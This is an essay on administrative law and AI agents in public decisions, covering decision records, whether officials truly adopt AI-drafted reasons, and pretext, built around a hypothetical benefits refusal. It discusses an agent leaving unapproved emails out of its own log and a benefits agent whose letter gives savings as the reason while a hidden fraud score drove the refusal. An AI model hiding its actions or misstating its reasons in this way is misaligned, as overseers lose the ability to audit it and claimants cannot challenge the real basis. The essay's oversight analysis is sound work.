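In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose "reviewability", which draws on the idea in English administrative law that a decision is a process that starts well before anyone decides and continues through its effects. An organisation should therefore keep records from each stage, including commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. Explanations of a model can miss problems that began elsewhere in the process. Perhaps the benefits office told its supplier in a planning meeting that joint or borrowed money was too complicated to handle. The minutes of that meeting would explain why the woman was refused better than any analysis of the model.

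They also warn against saving and disclosing everything. People can bury a problem in paper, deliberately or by not thinking about who will read it, and indiscriminate recording creates privacy risks. The woman's bank statements, for example, contain other people's names, and her sister never applied for anything. Reviewability is a method for choosing which records to keep, but it doesn't specify their format.

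Caputo would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the American administrative record. It would document the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system that an agency used in an action. Agencies could often reuse the same evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. Caputo also proposes a form of court deference to audited systems and a "material-model-change trigger". If an update in effect amended the rule the system applies, the trigger would require the agency to follow the procedure for changing a rule.

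The trigger could reveal an unnoticed change of policy that ordinary doctrine might miss, such as the benefits agent starting to count money held for relatives after an update. Deciding what is material is difficult, because an update might alter only one refusal in 5,000, yet everyone affected might be looking after a relative's money. The office would have to consider who was affected as well as how many. Even a perfect dossier would not show what the agent did with one woman's papers.

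*Record Sufficiency*, the November 2026 paper by Brandes, takes the single decision as its unit. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses:

1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
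4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the result not establish?
8. What must stay true for the result to hold?
9. Can someone work out the decision again, and which parts can nobody repeat?
10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it?

The best of the three refusal letters is adequate by the courts' standard, but it is a poor record because it answers only some of these questions. It explains the dispute, the evidence and the result, and it mentions an appeal. It does not say that an agent made the decision or where to send the appeal. It also fails to make clear that the refusal is not a finding that the woman lied, which could matter if another office reads the letter later. She needs all three of these points in the letter. The letter also leaves out how to repeat the decision,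 but that can stay in the file, where a reviewer would look for it.

Brandes separates four properties that people often confuse. Conformance covers what software can check from the record's form, such as whether each box is filled in. Adequacy means the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means the record is true. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record must be adequate and true, but the decision it describes may still be wrong.

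Two fictional records illustrate the difference. In one, Brandes rewrote a split vote as unanimous, and the record passed every automatic check. A reader could have discovered the lie only from another source, such as the voting system's own log. In the other, a program took a rule for changes made after a clinical trial had started and applied it to a change made before the trial started. That record was honest, so a careful reader could compare the dates and find the mistake.

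To see what automatic checks would catch, Brandes made 164 altered copies of three invented records, with one defect in each. A basic format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, missing details or internal contradictions. Three further checks caught these, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects, so the result doesn't show how many faults the checks would catch in real files.

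Brandes graded 25 of the statements of reasons that online platforms publish under the EU's Digital Services Act, each from a different platform. All identified the platform and the restriction. Eighteen had no text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. None included a way to challenge the decision, although the law requires platforms to include one in the version they send to the user. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required box for the facts, so software looking for blank boxes would have accepted it.

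This is a small study by one author, who wrote the questions with an existing record format in mind. A language model graded the 25 statements, 23 of which came from a single day. Brandes checked the grades, but no independent human coder did. Nobody has tested whether people given such records are better at challenging decisions. The paper's distinction between a complete form and a true one does not depend on those results, and it is the most useful part for a benefits office.

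The designs work best together, though none of them prevents the office from leaving something out. The dossier would show that the office had tested the agent, the decision record would show what happened to the woman's claim, and reviewability would cover the choices people made before the agent received any claims.

### Why one log is not enough

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a limit on what any such log can establish. In Zhao's example, a firm's agent needs a person's approval for each email it sends, and its log lists two emails, both approved. Those may be the only emails it sent, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. An auditor who sees only the log has the same evidence in both cases and so must reach the same verdict. Since either answer about whether every email was approved would be wrong in one of the cases,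 the only safe verdict is that the log cannot settle the question.

Making a log tamper-proof doesn't ensure that it was complete or accurate to begin with. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that later edits can be detected if an outsider holds a copy of the codes. But a hash chain can't reveal an email that the agent never logged. Zhao reports an experiment by other researchers in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the system detected all 28.

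The solution is to have a second writer keep a separate log. If every outgoing email must pass through a mail gateway that the agent's team does not control, the auditor can compare the gateway's log with the agent's. In the paper's invented example, the gateway's log lists four emails and the agent's lists only three. If the approvals log is complete, a single unapproved email is enough to prove a breach. Proving that every email had approval takes more, because the auditor also needs evidence that no email bypassed the gateway. The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and independent.

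American courts, by contrast, presume that the agency's own record is complete. That presumption may be reasonable for officials, because it would be expensive to have someone else record what each of them does. A second log of an AI agent's actions is cheap, but making it independent is harder. Zhao counts another team in the same firm as independent if the agent's team cannot alter its records. But if a benefits office's IT department keeps the log, a woman suing the office still has to rely on records kept by the party she is suing.

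### Did the agent open the sister's letter?

Suppose the refusal contains the sentence "you sent us nothing else to show that the money is hers", and the woman insists that she uploaded a letter from her sister with her claim. The website that received her files, the server that stores them, and the agent's own log could each hold evidence of whether she did.

If the website has no trace of the letter, she may have forgotten to attach it, or the upload may have failed unnoticed. The office could avoid most such disputes by automatically sending each claimant a receipt listing the files it received. She would then have a record that the office could not later change.

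If the website shows that the letter arrived, the letter belongs in the administrative record even if the agent never opened it, just as ACUS would include an unread public comment. If the agent could reach the letter only through the storage server, and the server's complete log contains no request for it, the agent did not open it. The agent's own log could not prove this, because the software might have failed to record an entry. If the agent did not open the letter, a court applying *State Farm* could find that the office had ignored the most important evidence in the claim.

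The server might instead show that the agent requested the letter, but the model still may not have received its contents. The sister may have written by hand, and the scanning software may have turned the page into a few stray characters. Or the letter may have come at the end of a long file that the software cut off before passing it to the model. The record therefore needs both the original letter and the text that reached the model. An office that kept only the entry "document opened" would appear to have considered evidence that the model never received.

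The last possibility is that the full text reached the model, but neither the chain of thought nor the refusal mentions it. The agent may have treated the letter as worthless or overlooked it among the bank statements. The logs do not show which happened, but the woman could at least use them to prove that the sentence saying she had sent nothing else was false.

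## Whose reasons count when an AI system drafts or decides

A refusal letter drafted by an AI system would probably carry an official's name, even if no official had read it. Logs can record what the model received, but not whether the letter's reasons are those of someone with the power to refuse the claim. Legislation gives that power to a particular person or body, and courts expect the letter to give that person's or body's own reasons. The basic rules come from disputes about ministers who signed what their staff had written.

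### "The one who decides must hear"

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The law entitled the agents to a full hearing first. They brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments but the Secretary had not.

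He meant that the Secretary had to weigh the evidence himself, not that he had to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift it first. The Court left open whether the Secretary could delegate the whole task. If he could, the assistant who held the hearing would also have to make the order.

When the case went back, Secretary Henry Wallace testified that he had read parts of the record to get the gist, read the agents' briefs and discussed the case with his staff. The agents won again at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). Officials who had argued the government's side had drafted the findings, and Wallace had accepted them with few changes without giving the agents a chance to respond. The Court objected to that secrecy, not to the use of a draft. It also discouraged judges from probing an official's mental processes,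 which has made the 1936 rule hard to enforce.

Ministers and agency heads sign staff drafts every day. Lawyers can describe this as adoption, in which an authorised official takes reasons drafted by someone or something else as her own. English courts accept this fairly readily. Since *Carltona* (1943), they have generally treated a department official's decision as the minister's own. When councillors follow a planning officer's advice, courts usually infer that they shared the officer's reasons. Dover's council could not rely on that inference because it had rejected its officers' advice.

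Australian courts have set stricter limits where a statute requires a minister to consider something personally. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider people's representations about an Aboriginal sacred site, but relied on a summary of important ones. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes Justice Kiefel's objection that a minister who does this considers only "someone else's view of them". In *Carrascalao* (2017), a minister cancelled two men's visas after spending at most 43 minutes on more than 700 pages. The court held that this was too little time to engage with both cases.

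A benefits office can divide its claims among hundreds of employees, so the minister does not have to read them. But if the office says that an official decided a claim, that official has to know what the claimant submitted. How much the official must do depends on whether the AI summarises the file, recommends an outcome, writes up a decision the official has already made, or decides alone.

### AI summarises the file

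Whoever summarises a file chooses what the decision-maker sees first, and sometimes all that she sees. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, now uses AI to summarise material in asylum cases. One tool condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Another finds and summarises official information about the applicant's country. The caseworker still decides the claim, so the reasons in a refusal are hers, provided she knows what the applicant said and hasn't relied on the AI summary alone.

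The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with interview summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster. Quality checkers upheld a similar proportion of decisions with and without the summaries, but specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore did not test what happens when a bad summary reaches a caseworker.

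The department gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. In October, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that specialists had checked about 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July. This is an estimate based on about 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. The specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 22 per cent at the first stage, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of the 56 summaries that went to a second stage, 30 failed. The tool for country information had no equivalent checks.

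The failure rates of 9 and 22 per cent come from different tests, so they do not prove that the tool got worse. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains that a summary now fails if checkers find it useless for orientation or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for this does not make it fail. In the pilot, by contrast, reviewers removed summaries with missing information.

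Omissions are especially hard for a caseworker to notice. The applicant would be more likely to spot them, but the Home Office does not show applicants the summary or tell them that AI wrote it.

Open Rights Group is campaigning to ban AI from immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. In March it published a legal opinion it had commissioned, which found that the department was probably acting unlawfully. The group's figures deserve more weight than its descriptions, because they come from ministers' answers and official replies to information requests.

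The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy, and "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department has promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspector is considering an investigation.

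Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only by replacing part of that reading. That doesn't quite follow, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything. For better evidence, the Home Office could check its logs to see whether caseworkers opened the transcript and for how long, and its decision letters to see whether they relied on passages the summary had left out.

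### AI recommends an outcome

When a model recommends a refusal and gives reasons for it, the official's signature should mean that she considered those reasons and could have rejected them. Pasquale describes a plan in Nevada that would make this difficult. In appeals over unemployment benefits, a model reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a ruling, which a human referee signs if he agrees. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

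Agreeing is much less trouble than disagreeing, because a referee who disagrees has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. A careless signature may also be hard to undo, because a reviewing court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

Ascher and Lewis consider a more extreme plan in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. In 2025 the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. A person would have had 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second to review each public comment.

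Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency working this way would abandon its duties to deliberate and explain. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider public comments before issuing rules, and an appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach that duty. They also think an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the results. They admit that agencies may never use AI with so little review, and they do not address milder uses.

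The time an official spent on a file means little until someone compares it with the file's length and difficulty. Twelve minutes is absurdly short for a national regulation but might be plenty for one woman's bank statements.

The rate of disagreement is also easy to misread, because it depends on the agent's accuracy as well as the official's care. If an agent gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, an official who reviews 1,000 recommendations should find about 20 to reject, and one who rejects none has probably stopped reading. But if the agent is more accurate, even a careful official will find little to reject. The office could plant a few recommendations that it knows are wrong, count how many the official catches, and correct the rest before any letter goes out.

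Pasquale discusses a related idea, "thoughtfulness audits", which the law professor Adam Samaha considered with reservations. Samaha worried that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, that audits cost money, and that the courts calling for more thought often cannot organise audits. Planted mistakes make rubber-stamping easier to define and verify, and an office that runs its own review software could insert them cheaply.

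An official's edits to an AI draft are good evidence that she considered its reasons if they change a finding, but not if they only correct punctuation. She should also know that AI produced the recommendation, since she may otherwise trust it as she would a colleague's work. In the litigation over humanities grants, nobody had told the acting chairman that ChatGPT had been used.

Officials may also become worse at disagreeing with an AI system's recommendations. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions widespread concern about "cognitive surrender" among students, who may never develop skills in research, writing and critical thinking if language models do their assignments. The same could happen to an official who approves recommendations for years without deciding a claim from the original papers, and her signature, though sincere, would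 then give little assurance that a recommendation was right.

In England, the official may have to ask questions about the agent as well as the claim. The rule comes from *Tameside* (1976), where Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out its predecessor's plan to replace them. The education secretary ordered it to follow the old plan, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils. He lost because he had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

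Huq argues that where an official relies substantially on AI, this duty includes checking whether the system is suitable and reliable. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. Huq thinks this test is flexible enough, while Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook, questions whether it is strict enough for AI. On Huq's approach, the official in the savings case would probably need to know how well the agent handles disputes about who owns money, because a 98 per cent success rate across all claims could hide poor results on those disputes.

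### AI writes up a human decision

An official may decide first and then ask a model to write the letter, in which case the decision is clearly hers but the reasons in the letter may not be. Suppose she sees the balance of 11,400, doesn't believe that anyone would look after 2,000 for a sister, and types "refuse, over the limit". The model checks the file and writes the adequate letter, which cites the name on the account and the year of statements. Those reasons are better than hers, but they played no part in her decision.

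A court applying *Chenery* or *Ermakov* might never notice that the letter's reasons were not the official's own, because the letter would arrive on time. The office can guard against this by having the official write a short, dated note of the facts and the rule she relied on before the model starts drafting. A reviewer can then compare the note with the letter. If the draft contains a good point that she missed, she can check it against the file and reconsider the claim before sending anything. If she still refuses the claim, the letter can honestly include that point among her reasons.

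Judges have long used clerks in much the same way, but Pasquale rejects the comparison with AI. He argues that a model only predicts the next piece of text, and that it has no experience of the world or of the hardship a refusal can cause. His point about prediction is weak, because how a system produces text does not settle whether its legal reasoning is sound. The lack of experience of hardship matters more when deciding an asylum claim than when applying a savings limit. Pasquale's better argument is that cases such as *Tickner* require the decision-maker to think about the claimant's own submissions, whoever wrote the memo.

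A clerk can warn the judge that an opinion "won't write", meaning that the reasoning doesn't support the result, but a model instructed to justify a refusal will usually produce a justification. The official also has to check the facts. Pasquale notes that staff of two US federal judges used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and mentioned people who were not in the case.

### AI decides alone

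If no official takes part in a decision, there may be nobody whose reasons a decision letter could report. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how badly this can turn out for the recipient. Joseph Pintarich owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. A tax officer typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter agreed to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January 2015 and described that sum as including interest.

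Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow from a bank, and he paid on time. In 2016 the tax office waived only part of the interest. He argued that the office had already waived nearly all of it in the letter. The officer replied that he had not read the letter before it went out, could not explain the sentence about interest, and had never decided whether to waive anything.

The court ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought it unlikely to happen often. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear an appeal.

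Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was doing the agency's normal work and whether people outside the agency would understand the result as a decision. If an official dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread, he cannot later deny that he made a decision. Kerr also warned that automated systems were making the majority's idea of a decision "an artefact of the past".

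Kerr had the better argument. The majority's approach lets an office disown a favourable letter after someone has relied on it. If an AI agent refused the woman's claim and nobody at the office had considered it, the same approach might mean that her claim was still undecided, and she would still have no money. But *Pintarich* involved a human who made a mistake with a template, and the judges did not have to rule on a system that an agency had authorised to decide by itself.

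Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's own. Kerr cited one from 2011 on registering business names. Pressure for wider reform grew after Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make with personal information. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the recent and planned reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

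### Can an agent owe anyone reasons?

A law can make an agency responsible for a computer's decision, but that doesn't mean a person reasoned about it. Someone might therefore argue that an AI agent acting alone cannot satisfy a duty to give reasons. On this view, a reason is a consideration that somebody took to count for or against a decision, and the agent has no mind with which to do this. It also holds no office, so nobody can dismiss it, question it in Parliament or hold it to an oath. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) describes an article that asks a related question about courts, which is whether the duty to give reasons limits how far judges can use AI before their judgments change their legal character.

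The usual reply is that the duty belongs to the public body, not the AI agent. The benefits office has the power to refuse claims, so it must explain its refusals, whatever software it used. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, likewise calls for enforceable accountability for agencies' AI, including their vendors' use of it. Ascher and Lewis quote an appeals court that insisted, about earlier computer models, that final responsibility stays "with the agency rather than the computer". Courts also routinely expect councils and commissions to give reasons, although public bodies do not have minds either.

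This reply establishes who must give reasons, but it leaves open what reasons they can give. A council's reasons come from people who read the papers and voted. When the agent works alone, no one at the office has considered the sister's money, so the office cannot truthfully say that someone did.

The office can, however, adopt some reasons before any claim arrives. An official can decide that money in a sole-name account counts as the claimant's unless there is evidence otherwise, put that rule in the agent's instructions, and defend it later. But nobody can adopt a finding about a letter before the agent has read it. For such findings, either legislation has to treat the agent's findings as the office's own, or an official has to consider the evidence before the office sends a refusal.

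Pasquale accepts full automation for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as a fishing licence, if people can appeal to a human reasonably quickly. A claimant with 11,400 who disputes nothing has a simple case, though the stakes for her may be high. The woman's case is harder, and an official should look at it, because the office has to decide whether to believe her and she loses her income if it does not.

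If the office lets the agent refuse her anyway, it should have to treat the refusal letter as its own. If her sister's letter then turns up on the server, the office should not be able to do what the Australian tax office did and disown the letter it sent by showing that nobody there had read it.

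## Stated reasons and real reasons: the law of pretext

Even if the benefits office stands by its letter, the letter may not give the agent's real reason for refusing the claim. Lawyers call a stated reason that was not the real one a pretext. Suppose the office buys a fraud score from 0 to 100 for each claimant and gives it to the agent. The woman scores 87 because she moved recently and once shared a phone number with someone who had to repay benefits. The agent refuses her claim because of the score, then sends the best of the three letters, which is factually correct but discusses only her savings. She tries to prove that the 2,000 belongs to her sister, without ever learning that the phone number counted against her.

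American courts condemn pretext but seldom look for it, because looking usually means asking what was in an official's mind.

### Questioning the Secretary

The dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time in 1941. The Secretary of Agriculture had set fees for the years 1933 to 1937, and those fees would determine who received more than half a million dollars that a court was holding. At the trial, the livestock agents' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the evidence and which subordinates he had consulted. They stressed that he had disregarded a memo in which one of his officials raised points in the agents' favour.

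In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary of Agriculture "should never have been subjected to this examination" about how he reached his decision. Lawyers may not question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought courts owed agencies the same respect. He also rejected a claim that the Secretary had shown bias by writing a letter to the New York Times attacking one of the Court's earlier rulings, because an official with strong views can still decide a case fairly.

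*Overton Park* later confirmed an exception for challengers who make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The Supreme Court first found in 2019 that a challenger had met this test.

### The census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters from electoral districts that dilute their votes. Courts in such cases count the citizens of voting age in a district, and the existing survey of citizenship had no figures for individual census blocks. The Census Bureau expected the question to discourage some noncitizens from responding. It recommended using other agencies' records instead, but Ross decided to use the records and ask the question too.

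Eidelson recounts that Ross told Congress he was "responding solely" to the Justice Department's request. After opponents sued, Ross filed a second memo disclosing that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked whether Justice would request it. The trial judge ordered Commerce to complete its record, and the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages.

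The papers showed that Ross began work on the question about a week after taking office, with no mention of voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted it but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". He first approached the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. Their letter requesting the question drew heavily on material from Ross's staff, and the department then declined to talk with the Census Bureau about other ways of getting the data.

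In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for two different majorities of the U.S. Supreme Court. With the other conservatives, he held that Commerce Secretary Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census was reasonable and supported by the evidence. With the liberals, he held that the voting-rights explanation for it seemed contrived, and he sent the decision back. He found nothing improper in any single step, since new Cabinet members often arrive with plans and look for allies. But the evidence as a whole did not fit the claim that the department was answering a routine request. He wrote that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The deadline for the form was the same month as the ruling, and the census went ahead without the question.

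Even in this case, Ross never had to testify, because the Supreme Court had blocked his deposition. Roberts held that the trial judge had allowed the questioning of other officials too early, although the fuller record later justified most of it.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before overturned a decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act lists six grounds for setting aside agency action, and none of them requires judges to look for pretext. Thomas accepted that a decision might lack support if the stated reason "did not factor at all" into it, but he thought the papers showed only that Ross had several reasons. He wrote that a distrustful judge with a corkboard, pins and string could make a conspiracy out of such facts. Justice Alito thought the Act gave courts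 no power to review the census question, let alone to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

Thomas was right that opponents can accuse officials of pretext over almost any major decision. But inferring pretext in this case took little speculation, because the department's own papers described the search for a rationale.

### Pretext since 2019

Thomas hoped that the ruling would be "a ticket good for this day and this train only", but it has not been. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) concerned the President's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements. The law allows removal only "for cause". Roberts warned that if this standard were too weak, any past misstep could become "a ready pretext", and he repeated his line about naiveté. Kavanaugh, who had joined Thomas's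 dissent in 2019, joined Roberts this time.

Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* argues that *Cook* lets judges look into a president's motives as well as an agency's. It also mentions a narrower reading, that the Court required only a serious cause for removal. The narrower reading is safer because the Court decided the case on the ground that Cook had received no proper notice or chance to respond.

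Judges find evidence of pretext in unexplained departures from normal practice, inconsistent records and officials' public statements, according to *The Limits of Deference* (McPherson, 2026). When the Interior Department stopped work on the Revolution Wind project in August 2025, partly on national security grounds, the developer quoted President Trump telling a rally, "We're not going to do the wind thing." A judge let the work continue during the lawsuit. That ruling does not settle whether the security concerns were genuine. An AI agent does not make speeches, so a claimant who suspects it refused her for a hidden reason needs another kind of evidence.

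### How much the stated reason must matter

Neither Roberts nor Thomas expected Ross to disclose every motive. Roberts wrote that politics, public relations and foreign affairs routinely influence policy without appearing in the explanation. If the stated reason is genuine and supports the decision, a judge can review an actual basis for the decision and the person affected can dispute it. A duty to disclose every other motive would invite lawyers to question officials in nearly every case.

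That leaves open how much the stated reason must have contributed to the decision. Thomas read the majority as condemning only a reason that played no part. Eidelson would also require the agency to have regarded the reason as sufficient by itself. In his example, a man with a contagious illness skips a visit to a relative in a nursing home and gives the illness as his reason. The illness did influence him, but the excuse is misleading because he cared far more about watching television and would have gone if the cable had been out.

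The fraud score could have affected the woman's claim in a similar way. Perhaps the agent found the bank statements inconclusive, and the score led it to disbelieve her about the 2,000. The savings reason would still have played a part in the refusal, so the letter would be acceptable on Thomas's reading. It would fail on Eidelson's, because the agent would not have refused her on the cited evidence alone. Eidelson's test is better for a system that weighs many inputs together, because one of them will often decide the outcome, and she cannot answer a suspicion that nobody has told her about.

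Eidelson sensibly adds that a fact isn't necessarily someone's reason for a decision just because they might have decided differently without it. The man might also have gone if his relative had been in greater need, but her lack of need was not his reason for staying at home. Likewise, the agent might have paid the woman if her sister had written to the office, but that doesn't make the sister's silence evidence of a hidden motive.

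An explanation can also contain a genuine, sufficient reason alongside invented ones. Eidelson suggests that a court could require the agency to start again without the invented reasons. These waste a claimant's time, because she has to answer all of them before she finds out which reason mattered.

### Four defects in a reason

A reason can be inadequate, late, unsupported by the record or pretextual, and it can have any one of these defects without the others. Each example below has just one:

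| Reason given | Adequate? | On time? | Supported by the record? | The real reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter says only "savings over the limit". The agent did refuse for that reason, after considering the sister's 2,000. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An official refuses because she doubts the story about the sister, but first explains this at the hearing. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The letter carefully explains a refusal based on savings of 11,400. The agent relied on that figure, but the bank statement says 1,140. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
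| The letter carefully explains why the 2,000 counts as hers, but the fraud score drove the refusal. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Roberts in effect put Ross's explanation in the last row. Justice Breyer, writing for the four liberals, found it unsupported as well, because the evidence suggested the question would make citizenship data less accurate.

A reviewer can usually find the first three defects by reading the explanation, checking its date and comparing it with the file. A pretextual letter can pass all these checks. To expose it, the reviewer needs evidence of how the decision-maker reached the decision.

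### Pretext without intention

"Pretext" suggests a person who knows the real reason and hides it. Whether a language model has intentions at all is disputed, and a court should not have to settle that question to decide a benefit claim.

If the office instructed its agent never to mention fraud scores and to cite savings whenever possible, this would be ordinary pretext, because the staff would have decided to mislead claimants and the instructions would prove it. But the software could produce the same letter without any such plan. One part might refuse the claim because of the fraud score, while another part writes the letter using only the file and the verdict. The letter would then misstate the reason for the refusal, although nobody meant to deceive the claimant.

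People also leave out causes of their decisions, perhaps without noticing. *Judge AI* (2026) compares a GPT model with 31 human judges who had decided an appeal against a conviction in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. Sympathy seemed to influence the judges, but they avoided mentioning it in their written reasons. A few voted to reverse the conviction after giving reasons that pointed towards upholding it. The sample was small, and the judges had only an hour, so some of these mismatches may have been slips.

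The census ruling gives courts a way to deal with unintended pretext. Challengers need strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour before they can question officials, but Roberts rejected Ross's explanation, without calling him a liar, because it did not match how the department had made the decision. Eidelson reaches the same result by considering what a statement represents to the public. A letter that says "we refused your claim because" tells the woman that the stated reason produced the refusal, so if it did not, the letter is false even if nobody meant to mislead her.

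A mismatch between the stated and real reasons should therefore be enough to overturn the refusal, while intent to mislead should matter for whether to punish the people responsible. If an office learns that its letters leave out the fraud score and keeps sending them, it can no longer call the omission an accident.

### Testing a machine

Courts justify limits on probing officials' minds partly by comity, the respect one public institution owes another. Roberts called such inquiries "a substantial intrusion" into another branch of government. The other justification is practical. A SCOTUSblog commentary on the census case points out that the more questioning courts allow, the more opponents can search depositions for any hint of pretext, which burdens busy officials.

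These justifications fit software poorly. Testing an agent does not take a Cabinet secretary away from work or question her honesty. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that AI systems are "white boxes" compared with human minds. Rerunning an agent can show whether a hidden factor changed the outcome, just as it can show whether a mistake did.

Suppose an expert runs the woman's claim 100 times in each of four versions, with these invented results:

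| | 11,400 in the account, 2,000 disputed | 9,400 in the account, nothing disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score of 87 | 91 refusals | 88 refusals |
| Fraud score of 10 | 14 refusals | 2 refusals |

Removing the disputed money while the score stays high prevents only 3 refusals, whereas lowering the score in her actual claim prevents 77. With a low score, the agent would usually have accepted what she said about her sister, so the savings reason was not sufficient by itself. If the agent had still refused about 90 times with the low score, the savings reason would have passed Eidelson's test.

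Comity arguably still applies, because officials chose the fraud score and wrote the agent's instructions. That is a good reason not to question them about why they bought the score, but a weaker reason to refuse to test how the agent uses it, since a method the office applies to thousands of claimants is more like a rule than a private thought.

Testing the agent would also give Thomas's distrustful judge plenty of material. A challenger who tries 1,000 changes to a claim, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, should expect about 50 to look important by chance even if none of them matters. The court could require the woman to name the factor she suspects before any testing, but she can do that only if the office discloses which inputs the agent received.

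The "white box" comparison is also overstated. Engineers can read every number inside a model without understanding what the numbers do together, and reruns cannot replace the record of the original run. The agent's written reasoning might supply some of the missing information if it is reliable.

Testing could also create a loophole like the one in the GDPR, because *Morgan* protects the thinking of any official who signs a refusal. A court could still allow tests of the recommendation the official received. These tests would show whether the score had shaped the recommendation, though they would not reveal the official's own reasons.

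In *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, Murray (2020) raises the more basic objection that the census ruling was wrong and that a sufficiently reasonable justification should stand even if it masks the agency's real reasoning. His argument is persuasive when a claimant admits to having 11,400 of her own, because the office must refuse her whatever the fraud score was. But in the woman's case, the office had to decide whether to believe her. A reasonable official could have gone either way, and in the test the agent usually believed her when the score was low. If a court upheld the letter because its reasons were good enough, it would uphold a refusal that the agent would probably not have made for those reasons.

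## Whether AI explanations report what drove the decision

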